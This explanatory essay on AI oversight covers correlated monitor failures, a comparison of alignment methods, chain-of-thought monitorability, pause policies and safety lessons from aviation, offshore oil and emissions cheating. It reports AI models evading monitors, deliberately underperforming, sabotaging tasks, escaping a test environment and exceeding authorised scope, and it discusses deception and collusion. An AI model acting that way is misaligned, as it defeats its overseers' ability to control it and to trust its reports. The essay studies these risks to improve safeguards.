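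The team can use its existing records to check whether two monitors share a weakness. Suppose a second monitor also misses 8% of harmful actions. If its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, the two together would miss 8% of 8%, or about six actions in 1,000, which is within the limit. But if the second monitor also reads only the chain of thought, it will miss the same 70 actions. The team therefore learns more by testing candidates on the 80 actions the first monitor missed than by comparing their overall scores.

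A substitute can also remove one weakness but introduce another. MONA is a training method meant to stop models from learning multi-step ways to cheat. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) points out that MONA makes developers more dependent on the quality of their oversight, a problem they then have to solve or at least limit.

Fit matters because developers usually build a language model in stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text gives it most of its abilities, and later training on examples and human feedback shapes how it uses them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider learning from human feedback and weak-to-strong training easy to add to this process. Debate and iterated amplification are harder because they assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together. A company that buys its agent from someone else may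 be able to use only methods that work from outside the model.

The safety tax can rule out a method that works perfectly. Dung and Mai's extreme example is a rule that nobody may build AI more capable than that of 2010. Such AI couldn't cause a catastrophe, but too many people want more capable AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a more realistic example, estimating that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that, according to a spokesperson, OpenAI would not pass this cost directly to customers. A smaller developer might find the same 20% harder to absorb.

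Researchers cannot easily predict when a method will be ready, partly because they make the fastest progress on problems that are quick to test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems looked for ways to train known kinds of misbehaviour out of another model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one processor, so a system could try hundreds of ideas. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. In a week, one processor could complete 336 half-hour attempts but only two three-day attempts, so success with failures that are quick to test is weak evidence of when a remedy for the slower ones will arrive.

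Developers can prepare by keeping methods in reserve. Dung and Mai suggest that if AI systems began seriously resisting shutdown, the option of switching to Thornley's agents, which have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, would help. That option would be much more useful if someone had already built such an agent at a realistic scale.

### Seven methods and seven failure modes

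Dung and Mai compared seven methods to see which would fail under the same conditions: debate, iterated amplification, weak-to-strong training, learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, representation engineering and Scientist AI. Learning from AI feedback replaces or supplements the human raters with a model that follows written principles. In representation engineering, researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions, with a stated degree of uncertainty, but wouldn't pursue goals of its own.

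They considered seven failure modes:

- Tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities increase in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in training, models develop a strong tendency to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people instead.
- Spillover: training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
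- Judging: evaluating work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

In the table below, "yes" means that Dung and Mai's own table marks the method as vulnerable:

| Method | Tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
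| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The first three methods have a low safety tax but share five weaknesses, so a company that combined them would get less protection than the number of methods suggests. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those weaknesses but have a high safety tax. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will accept it, and think publicly funded projects might be better placed to try these methods. Debate and representation engineering have an intermediate safety tax. Debate has five weaknesses and representation engineering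 has two, but they share only one. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, although the combination would still be vulnerable to bad generalisation.

Dung and Mai's table does not count deception and collusion as failure modes of iterated amplification, but in the text they warn that AI systems working on different parts of a task may deceive people or collude. They later add that early deception may defeat every method except debate and Scientist AI. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and it no longer belongs among the methods with the fewest, where Dung and Mai place it. They also count extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text but leave this open in the table.

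Several of the other ratings are questionable. Debate gets a "no" for deception because of proofs that honest debaters can win, but those proofs depend on assumptions that may not hold for something like a research plan. Representation engineering gets a "no" for capability because Dung and Mai expect it to work on arbitrarily capable systems, but nobody has been able to test this.

Counting weaknesses also treats them as equally likely and serious, when one near-certain failure could matter more than four remote ones. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. They chose a sample of methods and failure modes, and left out monitoring and safety tests. Their table is a reasonable guide to which combinations are worth testing, but a company can't use it to estimate how often any combination will fail.

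### What a shared failure costs

Defence in depth means using several safeguards at once, so that one can work when another fails. Dung and Mai illustrate its appeal with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the rate is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

Real safeguards will usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all of them at once. That cause then occurs in 1% of cases. In the remaining cases, each safeguard fails independently about 9.1% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The chance that n safeguards all fail is

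0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091ⁿ.

| Safeguards | Independent | A tenth of failures from a common cause | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 10% |

With three safeguards, even this small overlap makes joint failure about 11 times as likely as it would be if the safeguards failed independently. Adding seven more of the same kind barely helps, because the common cause still causes all ten to fail.

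It can make sense to choose a safeguard that fails more often if it fails for different reasons than the others. If the company replaced one of the three with an unrelated safeguard that failed half the time, the joint failure rate would drop from 1.1% to 0.9%. The company would have rejected that safeguard if it had compared only individual failure rates.

The overlap between AI systems may well be larger than a tenth. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable,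 and that a model judging others favours those that resemble it. A company that uses one model to write code, another to review it and a third to test it should therefore measure how often all three make the same mistake.

### Whether partial safety can make things worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that an extra safeguard could do harm, not just waste money. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Anyone who cares about her should refuse, because a fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from much higher could kill her. If a serious AI failure is likewise certain, and AI keeps getting more powerful, a safeguard that only delays the failure makes it worse.

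The argument depends heavily on how likely the later failure is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure today would do 1 unit of damage and that the damage doubles every year. A safeguard that only postpones a certain failure for three years would then raise the damage to 8 units. If the safeguard also gave people an even chance of avoiding failure altogether, the expected damage would still be 4 units. The safeguard would be worth having only if it reduced the chance of failure below one in eight.

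Optimists reply that safety could improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last. Powerful AI might help with safety, but they expect the balance between safety and danger to fluctuate, and a brief lapse later on could be disastrous.

Another reply is that people can limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that measures to limit damage depend on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it. They concede that some measures both prevent failures and soften them. Handles on the rock face, for example, would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down.

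A third group of critics also considers what happens after the first failure. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the terrorist then starts with the town, but saving the village is obviously still right. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but think the AI case is less clear, because an early failure might prompt precautions that prevent a later one, and a technology that seems safe might attract more money and become dangerous sooner.

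The objection is most convincing against a safeguard that prevents frequent small failures but not rare large ones, and that leads the system's owners to give it more power. The objection is much weaker if they don't give it more power. The company could therefore install a better monitor and leave the agent's permissions unchanged.

### Less revealing reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

The company's trouble with its monitor resembles a change that OpenAI reported in a real model. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

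Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. Forkast gives Astra a controllability score of 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text.

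OpenAI says that most of these results come from tests in which the model was following instructions to evade. In its other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is good news if the flags depended only on what the model did, but if they also depended on reading its reasoning, some of the improvement might come from Astra revealing less. The same failure can affect both evidence about alignment and evidence from monitoring, just as it can affect two monitors.

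Training could make written reasoning even less useful. A model that gets better scores when its reasoning looks good may learn to write for appearance. OpenAI tries to avoid grading the chain of thought for this reason, but disclosed that it had accidentally done so while training several earlier models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

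The other is the design of the model. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which can repeat part of its internal calculation before it writes anything. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. They said it hadn't necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If every leading company adopted such designs, they would all lose the same safeguard.

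OpenAI continues to pursue oversight. It still calls preserving chain-of-thought monitorability a core goal of its research, and it also wants ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. The first aims to repair the method and the second to replace it. Companies can reasonably pursue both, since nobody knows how long the repair will work.

Part of a replacement is already in use. OpenAI's monitoring system begins with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity every time it produces a piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. This reduces the dependence on written reasoning, but adding a second stage doesn't necessarily catch more harmful actions. If the investigators see only the cases that the classifiers pass on, both stages have to recognise a harmful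 action for the system to catch it. Two independent stages that each recognise 90% of harmful actions would then catch 81%, compared with 99% if both examined everything and a flag from either was enough.

### A smaller role for interpretability

Some interpretability researchers have become more modest about what their field can do alone. Dung and Mai note that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability is best thought of as one layer in a defence in depth.

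Filling that role is much easier than certifying that a model is honest. A tool that missed 70% of deceptive models couldn't certify honesty, but if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the other safeguards, adding it would reduce the number of deceptive models that got past them all by 30%. Dung and Mai think their comparison supports Nanda's view, because representation engineering, their example of an interpretability method, has different weaknesses from the cheap training methods.

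Representation engineering shares one weakness with chain-of-thought monitoring. Dung and Mai warn that combining it with training may teach a model to deceive more effectively, just as grading a model's written reasoning may teach it to write reassuring reasoning. Developers who trained a model against both kinds of monitor could make both unreliable. They could reduce that risk by never using one of them in training, even when it detects misbehaviour they would like to train away.

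### When no method is good enough

Suppose none of the candidates passes the company's checks. Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, the existing monitor lets through 8% of the agent's ten harmful attempts a day. That is 0.8 a day, or eight times the limit. The company can narrow what the agent does, wait, relax the objective or accept the risk.

For the first option, suppose nine in ten harmful attempts involve a few permissions that the agent rarely needs, such as deleting files.

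| Decision | What changes | Harmful actions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the use | The agent loses those permissions | 29 |
| Wait | The agent stays switched off | 0 |
| Relax the objective | The limit rises from one action in 100,000 to one in 12,500 | 292 |
| Accept the risk | The limit stays the same, but the agent runs anyway | 292 |

Narrowing the use works best here, because it keeps the harm below the original limit of about 36 a year while still letting the agent do most of its work. It depends on knowing which activities cause the harm and on the restrictions holding. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long tasks that had failed in ways the company's tests didn't cover. OpenAI paused internal access, added tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

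Later that month, OpenAI's restrictions also failed when its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. The company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models only if they have no live internet access. This limits the situations its other safeguards must handle, but only during training. As a model gains broader access, OpenAI expects to rely more on the model's alignment and on the controls around it.

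Waiting is even safer while it lasts. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after tightening security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

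OpenAI also kept the objective that a model stay within its authorised scope, and postponed a product that didn't reliably meet it. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within that scope, and that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release. In November, OpenAI said it was holding the model back because meeting its safety standards would take more time.

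A pause helps only if people can use the time to fix something. A few weeks may be enough to isolate a network or extend a monitor to more activities, but probably not to invent a way of auditing a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. A company that pauses should therefore state its conditions for resuming, and preferably let someone else check that they have been met. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but as of 22 October the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

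Safety cases could be the condition for resuming. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the debate about safety cases for frontier AI is at an early stage.

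OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what agents do and for alerts that automatically pause a run. They also limit how often models can recognise that they are in a test, and work has to stop if that limit is exceeded. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A model could therefore satisfy them and still need a separate argument before release.

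### Relaxing the objective and accepting the risk

The last two rows of the company's table have the same 292 harmful actions but different limits. If the company keeps its old limit, everyone can see that the agent exceeds it eightfold, and the search for a better monitor continues. If it raises the limit, the same agent passes. Raising the limit can be justified, for example if the company discovers that most "harmful" actions are slightly rude emails, but it is hard to justify if the only new information is that the monitor can't meet the old limit.

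OpenAI accepted some risk when it released Astra, acknowledging that models of its class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. To try to compensate, it monitored all external use that involved tools and relied mainly on the model's alignment. As Großmann argued, rare failures add up, so whether this is enough depends partly on scale.

Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 is an example of accepting the risk rather than relaxing the objective. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had found that leading companies' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards were insufficient. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that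 the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change concerns what a company will do when it lacks adequate safeguards, so a company can make it without altering its view of what adequate safeguards are.

There is a reasonable argument for such a condition. If one careful developer stops while less careful rivals continue, the most capable systems may end up with the companies least able to control them. But if two evenly matched companies both adopted the condition, neither would have to pause, however poor their safeguards were, because neither would have a significant lead.

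Companies may still choose to wait. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided to delay pretraining new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. But a voluntary delay doesn't assure rivals that the company will delay again.

### Agreeing to hold back together

To address this problem, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on 30 November 2026 for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They argue that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit, and the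 limits could rise as safeguards and human capabilities improved. In effect, Altman and Brockman would restrict the gap between AI and human capabilities until methods exist that can handle a wider one.

The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This condition doesn't name a technique, so a company whose models no longer produce readable reasoning could still meet it another way. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards. It would benefit from rules that slowed its rivals as well, which is a good reason to involve others in writing them.

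OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other evaluations, to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Perplexity is convenient because developers can calculate it throughout training with little compute.

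It is also a proxy with known gaps. InfoCom reports that Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' figures are difficult to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable by letting it reason for longer, without crossing the perplexity limit. The other evaluations would have to detect this. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

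The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer had already called for mandatory national requirements in the United States, with independent assessment, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane wrote that if developers can't meet a safety standard without slowing the growth of capabilities, the standard should come first. Such a law would remove the exception for companies without a lead, at least among American developers, but it would still need a measure of capability that an outside assessor could check.

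## What other technologies teach and where the comparison fails

Holding a system back until its safeguards are ready makes sense only if someone can eventually build them. People who expect this often point to technologies that failed for a long time before they worked.

### Flight and perpetual motion

For centuries, inventors built machines with flapping wings, and none carried a person into sustained flight. Flight was the objective and flapping was only one method, so these failures did not show that people would never fly. In 1799, the English engineer George Cayley designed an aircraft that got its lift from a fixed wing and its thrust from separate paddles. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with fixed wings and propellers. Similarly, people could still find a way to oversee capable AI even if debate and chain-of-thought monitoring both failed.

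Inventors also spent centuries on perpetual motion, trying unbalanced wheels, magnets and water mills that pumped their own water back uphill. Every design failed, and no new design could have worked, because a machine can't keep doing work without a source of energy.

A long list of failures looks much the same whether a goal is impossible or just hasn't been reached yet, so people needed other evidence to tell which was true. Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, but not that a machine could carry a person. If a bird were twice as long with the same proportions, it would have four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so each part of the wing would have to support twice as much. The astronomer Simon Newcomb used this kind of argument against flying machines in the early 1900s. But lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger bird could stay up by flying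 about 1.4 times as fast. The difficulty was real, and engineers overcame it with more speed and better engines.

The decisive evidence against perpetual motion is now the conservation of energy, which physicists formulated in the 1840s. The Paris Academy of Sciences had stopped examining proposals about 70 years earlier, in 1775. This was reasonable because repeated failure was already strong evidence against the objective. People partly understood that the designs failed for the same reason. A wheel driven by falling weights lost whatever it had gained when it lifted them again. In 1847, Hermann von Helmholtz used the impossibility of perpetual motion as a starting point for his account of energy.

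Birds showed that flight was possible, at least for small things. The equivalent for oversight would be a much less capable overseer who reliably corrects a more capable party without having to trust it. A few mathematical checks come close, such as the random tests that expose a false matrix product. They show that this kind of oversight is possible for some kinds of work, but they don't show that the same approach works for a business plan.

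Nobody has established an equivalent of conservation of energy for oversight, a law that ties what overseers can control to how capable they are. The impossibility proofs discussed earlier concern a different task, checking every possible program. The nearest candidate may be the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. Under this law, an overseer with only five responses can't deal with ten kinds of trouble that each need a different response. But one response, such as switching the system off, may deal with several kinds of trouble at once, so the law doesn't rule out a simple overseer.

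AI safety has neither a clear precedent for success nor a proof of impossibility. The history of flight shows that people can be wrong to give up on a goal after many methods fail, but not how likely they are to be wrong about AI safety.

### Has a less capable party overseen a more capable one?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested a mother and her baby as a model for people and more intelligent AI. The mother is far more capable than the baby, and she looks after it because evolution, upbringing and affection make her want to, not because the baby judges her work or corrects her mistakes. The example is good evidence that a capable party can care about a weaker one, but it doesn't show how the weaker one could oversee the other. When parents don't care, other adults, who are as capable as the parents, have to intervene.

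Clients oversee experts to some extent. A patient who can't judge a surgeon's technique can look at how many previous patients recovered, ask for a second opinion or rely on a licensing board. The second opinion and the licensing board both depend on other surgeons. For an AI system beyond human ability, the equivalent may be other AI systems, which can make the same mistakes as the first or collude with it.

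Institutions offer better examples because they have formal ways to correct officials who know more than their overseers. Rost (2026) examines several in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than most legislators, but legislators can check whether inflation is on target, question the bankers with help from staff economists, and appoint someone else. These controls are partly independent, so a bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee, and the government may still replace its governor.

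Rost also discusses the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. He was no more intelligent than the senators, though, and he lived among people who could punish him or ruin his reputation. Even among equals, the rule alone was not enough to limit a dictator's term, since later dictators kept their powers for longer.

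In the European Union, national parliaments can object to a proposed law that they think should be left to member states, and enough objections oblige the European Commission to review it. In 2012, objections from twelve parliaments forced a review for the first time. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because governments didn't support it. Rost points out that a formal but purely advisory check can appear to work when politics was mainly responsible for the outcome.

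Rost argues that such checks would fail together if the gap between legislators and an AI system became wide enough. Legislators could no longer follow the system's reasons, tell good answers from bad ones or know whether a sanction had worked, because all three require them to evaluate the system independently. The system might also influence the figures they used to judge it. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate, so the problem would remain even without hostile intent.

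This is a serious warning, but it doesn't say when the problem begins. Rost calls a gap "radical" once it weakens controls that work across smaller gaps, so those controls fail partly by definition. The practical question is how wide a gap must be to weaken the controls on a particular job. Legislators may lose track of a system's economic reasoning and still be able to see whether prices are rising. Rost also considers only a single AI system and says that several systems checking one another might do better in some respects.

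A gap in speed could cause trouble even without a gap in understanding. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Anthony Aguirre imagines a version of himself that thinks and acts a thousand times faster than everyone else. Even if he wanted to be a good employee, he would have to wait what felt like hours or days for each small piece of feedback. To him, a five-minute review would last about three and a half days, and an eight-hour night would last eleven months. His manager would have to leave most decisions to him or let him spend most of his time waiting.

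The human precedents show how people can manage a limited gap in capability by using visible results, independent experts and the power to dismiss someone. In none of them did people control something much more capable than everyone available to help them. The precedents are useful for AI whose work people can still check with help, but they provide little evidence about whether the same controls would work on a system far more capable than that.

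### How aviation law fixes an outcome

Aviation law shows how a regulator can require a level of safety without choosing the technology. Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards for transport aeroplanes requires that every catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, such as loss of control, whichever component causes it.

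The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, advisory circular 25.1309-1B, attaches numbers to these words:

| Severity | What it typically means | Required likelihood | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
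| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. European guidance on the equivalent rule explains where the figure came from. Older aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to have fewer than one serious accident from system failures in 10 million hours. They made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so they allowed each to occur at most once in a billion hours.

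The circular describes its procedures as an acceptable means of compliance, "but not the only means". One manufacturer might keep an aircraft controllable with several hydraulic systems and another with electrical backups. Both have to meet the same limit, and a company with a new design can propose a different way to show that the design meets it.

No manufacturer can show by test flights alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, that would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead measure the failure rates of components and calculate how they combine. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail during the same one-hour flight is one in 10 billion.

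That calculation relies heavily on the assumption of independence. In 1989, more than 100 people died after part of an engine burst on a United Airlines DC-10. The burst disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems, which were separate but within reach of the same pieces of metal.

Assumptions about people matter too. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that the pilots, who were the overseers in this design, would recognise the problem and correct it. In a 2019 safety recommendation report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all the alerts that such a failure could set off.

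Aviation regulators also treat software mistakes differently from worn components. A component may fail at a known average rate, while a program with a bug fails whenever the right conditions arise. Manufacturers therefore follow a development process that requires more reviews and tests as the possible consequences get worse. The precedent is weakest where AI developers would most like to use it, because regulators set an outcome for the whole system but rely heavily on the development process for software.

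Someone writing a rule for AI could copy the graded limits and the openness to new methods, but they couldn't expect the figure of one in a billion to mean much, because they lack both the accident record behind it and components whose failure rates can be combined so simply.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Workers on the night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a permit system meant to prevent this, but Lord Cullen's public inquiry found in 1990 that workers did not follow it properly and that recent government inspections had been too superficial to test the platform's safety.

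Cullen recommended that operators submit a safety case, and that regulations set goals where possible instead of prescribing equipment. Britain adopted this approach in the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992. An operator has to identify what could cause a major accident, show how it controls those risks, and get the regulator to accept the case before running the platform. The operator can choose, for example, between stronger walls and a layout that keeps the crew further from the gas.

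The arrangement works only if someone is willing to find the argument unconvincing. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers and that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, which its long service seemed to confirm. They collected support for that conclusion instead of looking for ways it might be false.

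AI developers could easily repeat the Nimrod mistake. A model that has worked for a year without a known disaster will seem safe to the people who use it every day, and they may also be the people who write its safety case. Offshore regulators know what a gas leak is and what it can do, but an AI regulator would have no experience of that kind to draw on when judging arguments about how a system might behave.

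### Cars built to pass a test

Vehicle emissions law also specifies an outcome. It limits how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit and lets the manufacturer choose how to stay within the limit. Volkswagen sold about half a million diesel cars in the United States that met the limit in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road.

The US Environmental Protection Agency explained how in a notice of violation dated 18 September 2015. The cars' software detected the official test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and reduced their effectiveness at other times, when emissions of nitrogen oxides were 10 to 40 times the permitted level.

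The test had been easy to recognise because the car was always on rollers, following the same published sequence of speeds. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the cheating after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. The European Union later added a road test, in which traffic and weather make the sequence much harder to predict.

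This gives some support to both sides of the argument about AI. A limit on the outcome wasn't enough, because regulators had checked a predictable proxy for it. But they discovered the deception without understanding the software, by measuring the same outcome under the conditions people cared about and withholding approval. They could also correct their mistake several years later, because the cars had not become harder to recall during the investigation, although the extra pollution had damaged people's health.

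### Jet engines, normal technology and space probes

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, makes the best-known comparison with jet engines. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he compares the fear that a slightly flawed superintelligence would immediately take over to fearing that engineers in 1960 would put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. He says nobody would be so stupid, and that airliners became very safe through decades of careful engineering. He adds that almost anyone can imagine hundreds of ways a turbojet might explode, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.

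LeCun has also argued that the worry comes too early, because people can't work out the details of making a machine safe before they have a design for it. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He still thinks human-level AI has no such design. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but says that current systems don't come close to people or animals in understanding the physical world or planning.

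The history of the first jet airliner supports the comparison, but it also shows that people can die while engineers learn to make a technology safe. The de Havilland Comet entered service in 1952, and in 1954 two of them broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the cabin burst, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. An earlier test cabin had lasted about 18,000, but engineers had first overloaded it to check its strength, which made the metal more resistant to fatigue. Investigators found the cause, the repair worked, and a redesigned Comet returned in 1958. *TIME* added a note to LeCun's account pointing out that this kind of trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

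LeCun accepts that mistakes will happen. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that getting AI slightly wrong "may hurt some people" but will not wipe out humanity. That claim doesn't follow from the history of jets. A jet crash can kill only the people aboard and those near the crash site, but people dispute whether a superintelligence's failures would be similarly limited. LeCun needs a separate argument, and he proposes hard-wiring AI with objectives and guardrails it cannot violate. This would be a good answer if it worked. He acknowledges that someone still has to design the guardrails, a task he compares to writing laws for people.

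In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, but over decades. Their reason is that organisations take a long time to adapt and are cautious when mistakes could have serious consequences. They argue that a system would have to prove itself on unimportant tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips when asked to fetch some quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. Self-driving cars developed in roughly this way over more than two decades, with safety limiting each stage of testing.

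Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the fear that competition will make AI companies careless. They cite meatpacking and aviation among several dangerous industries in which regulation stopped companies from passing the cost of accidents on to others. They think nuclear power is a better comparison for civilian AI than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build weapons but not to build unsafe power stations, whose accidents would harm their own people. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from this argument.

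Their view doesn't depend on perfectly aligned models. They favour controls that fall between trusting the AI completely and having a person approve every action, such as audits, restricted permissions, reversible actions and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. These controls are substantial options for current systems, and the invented company used one when it removed its agent's most dangerous permissions.

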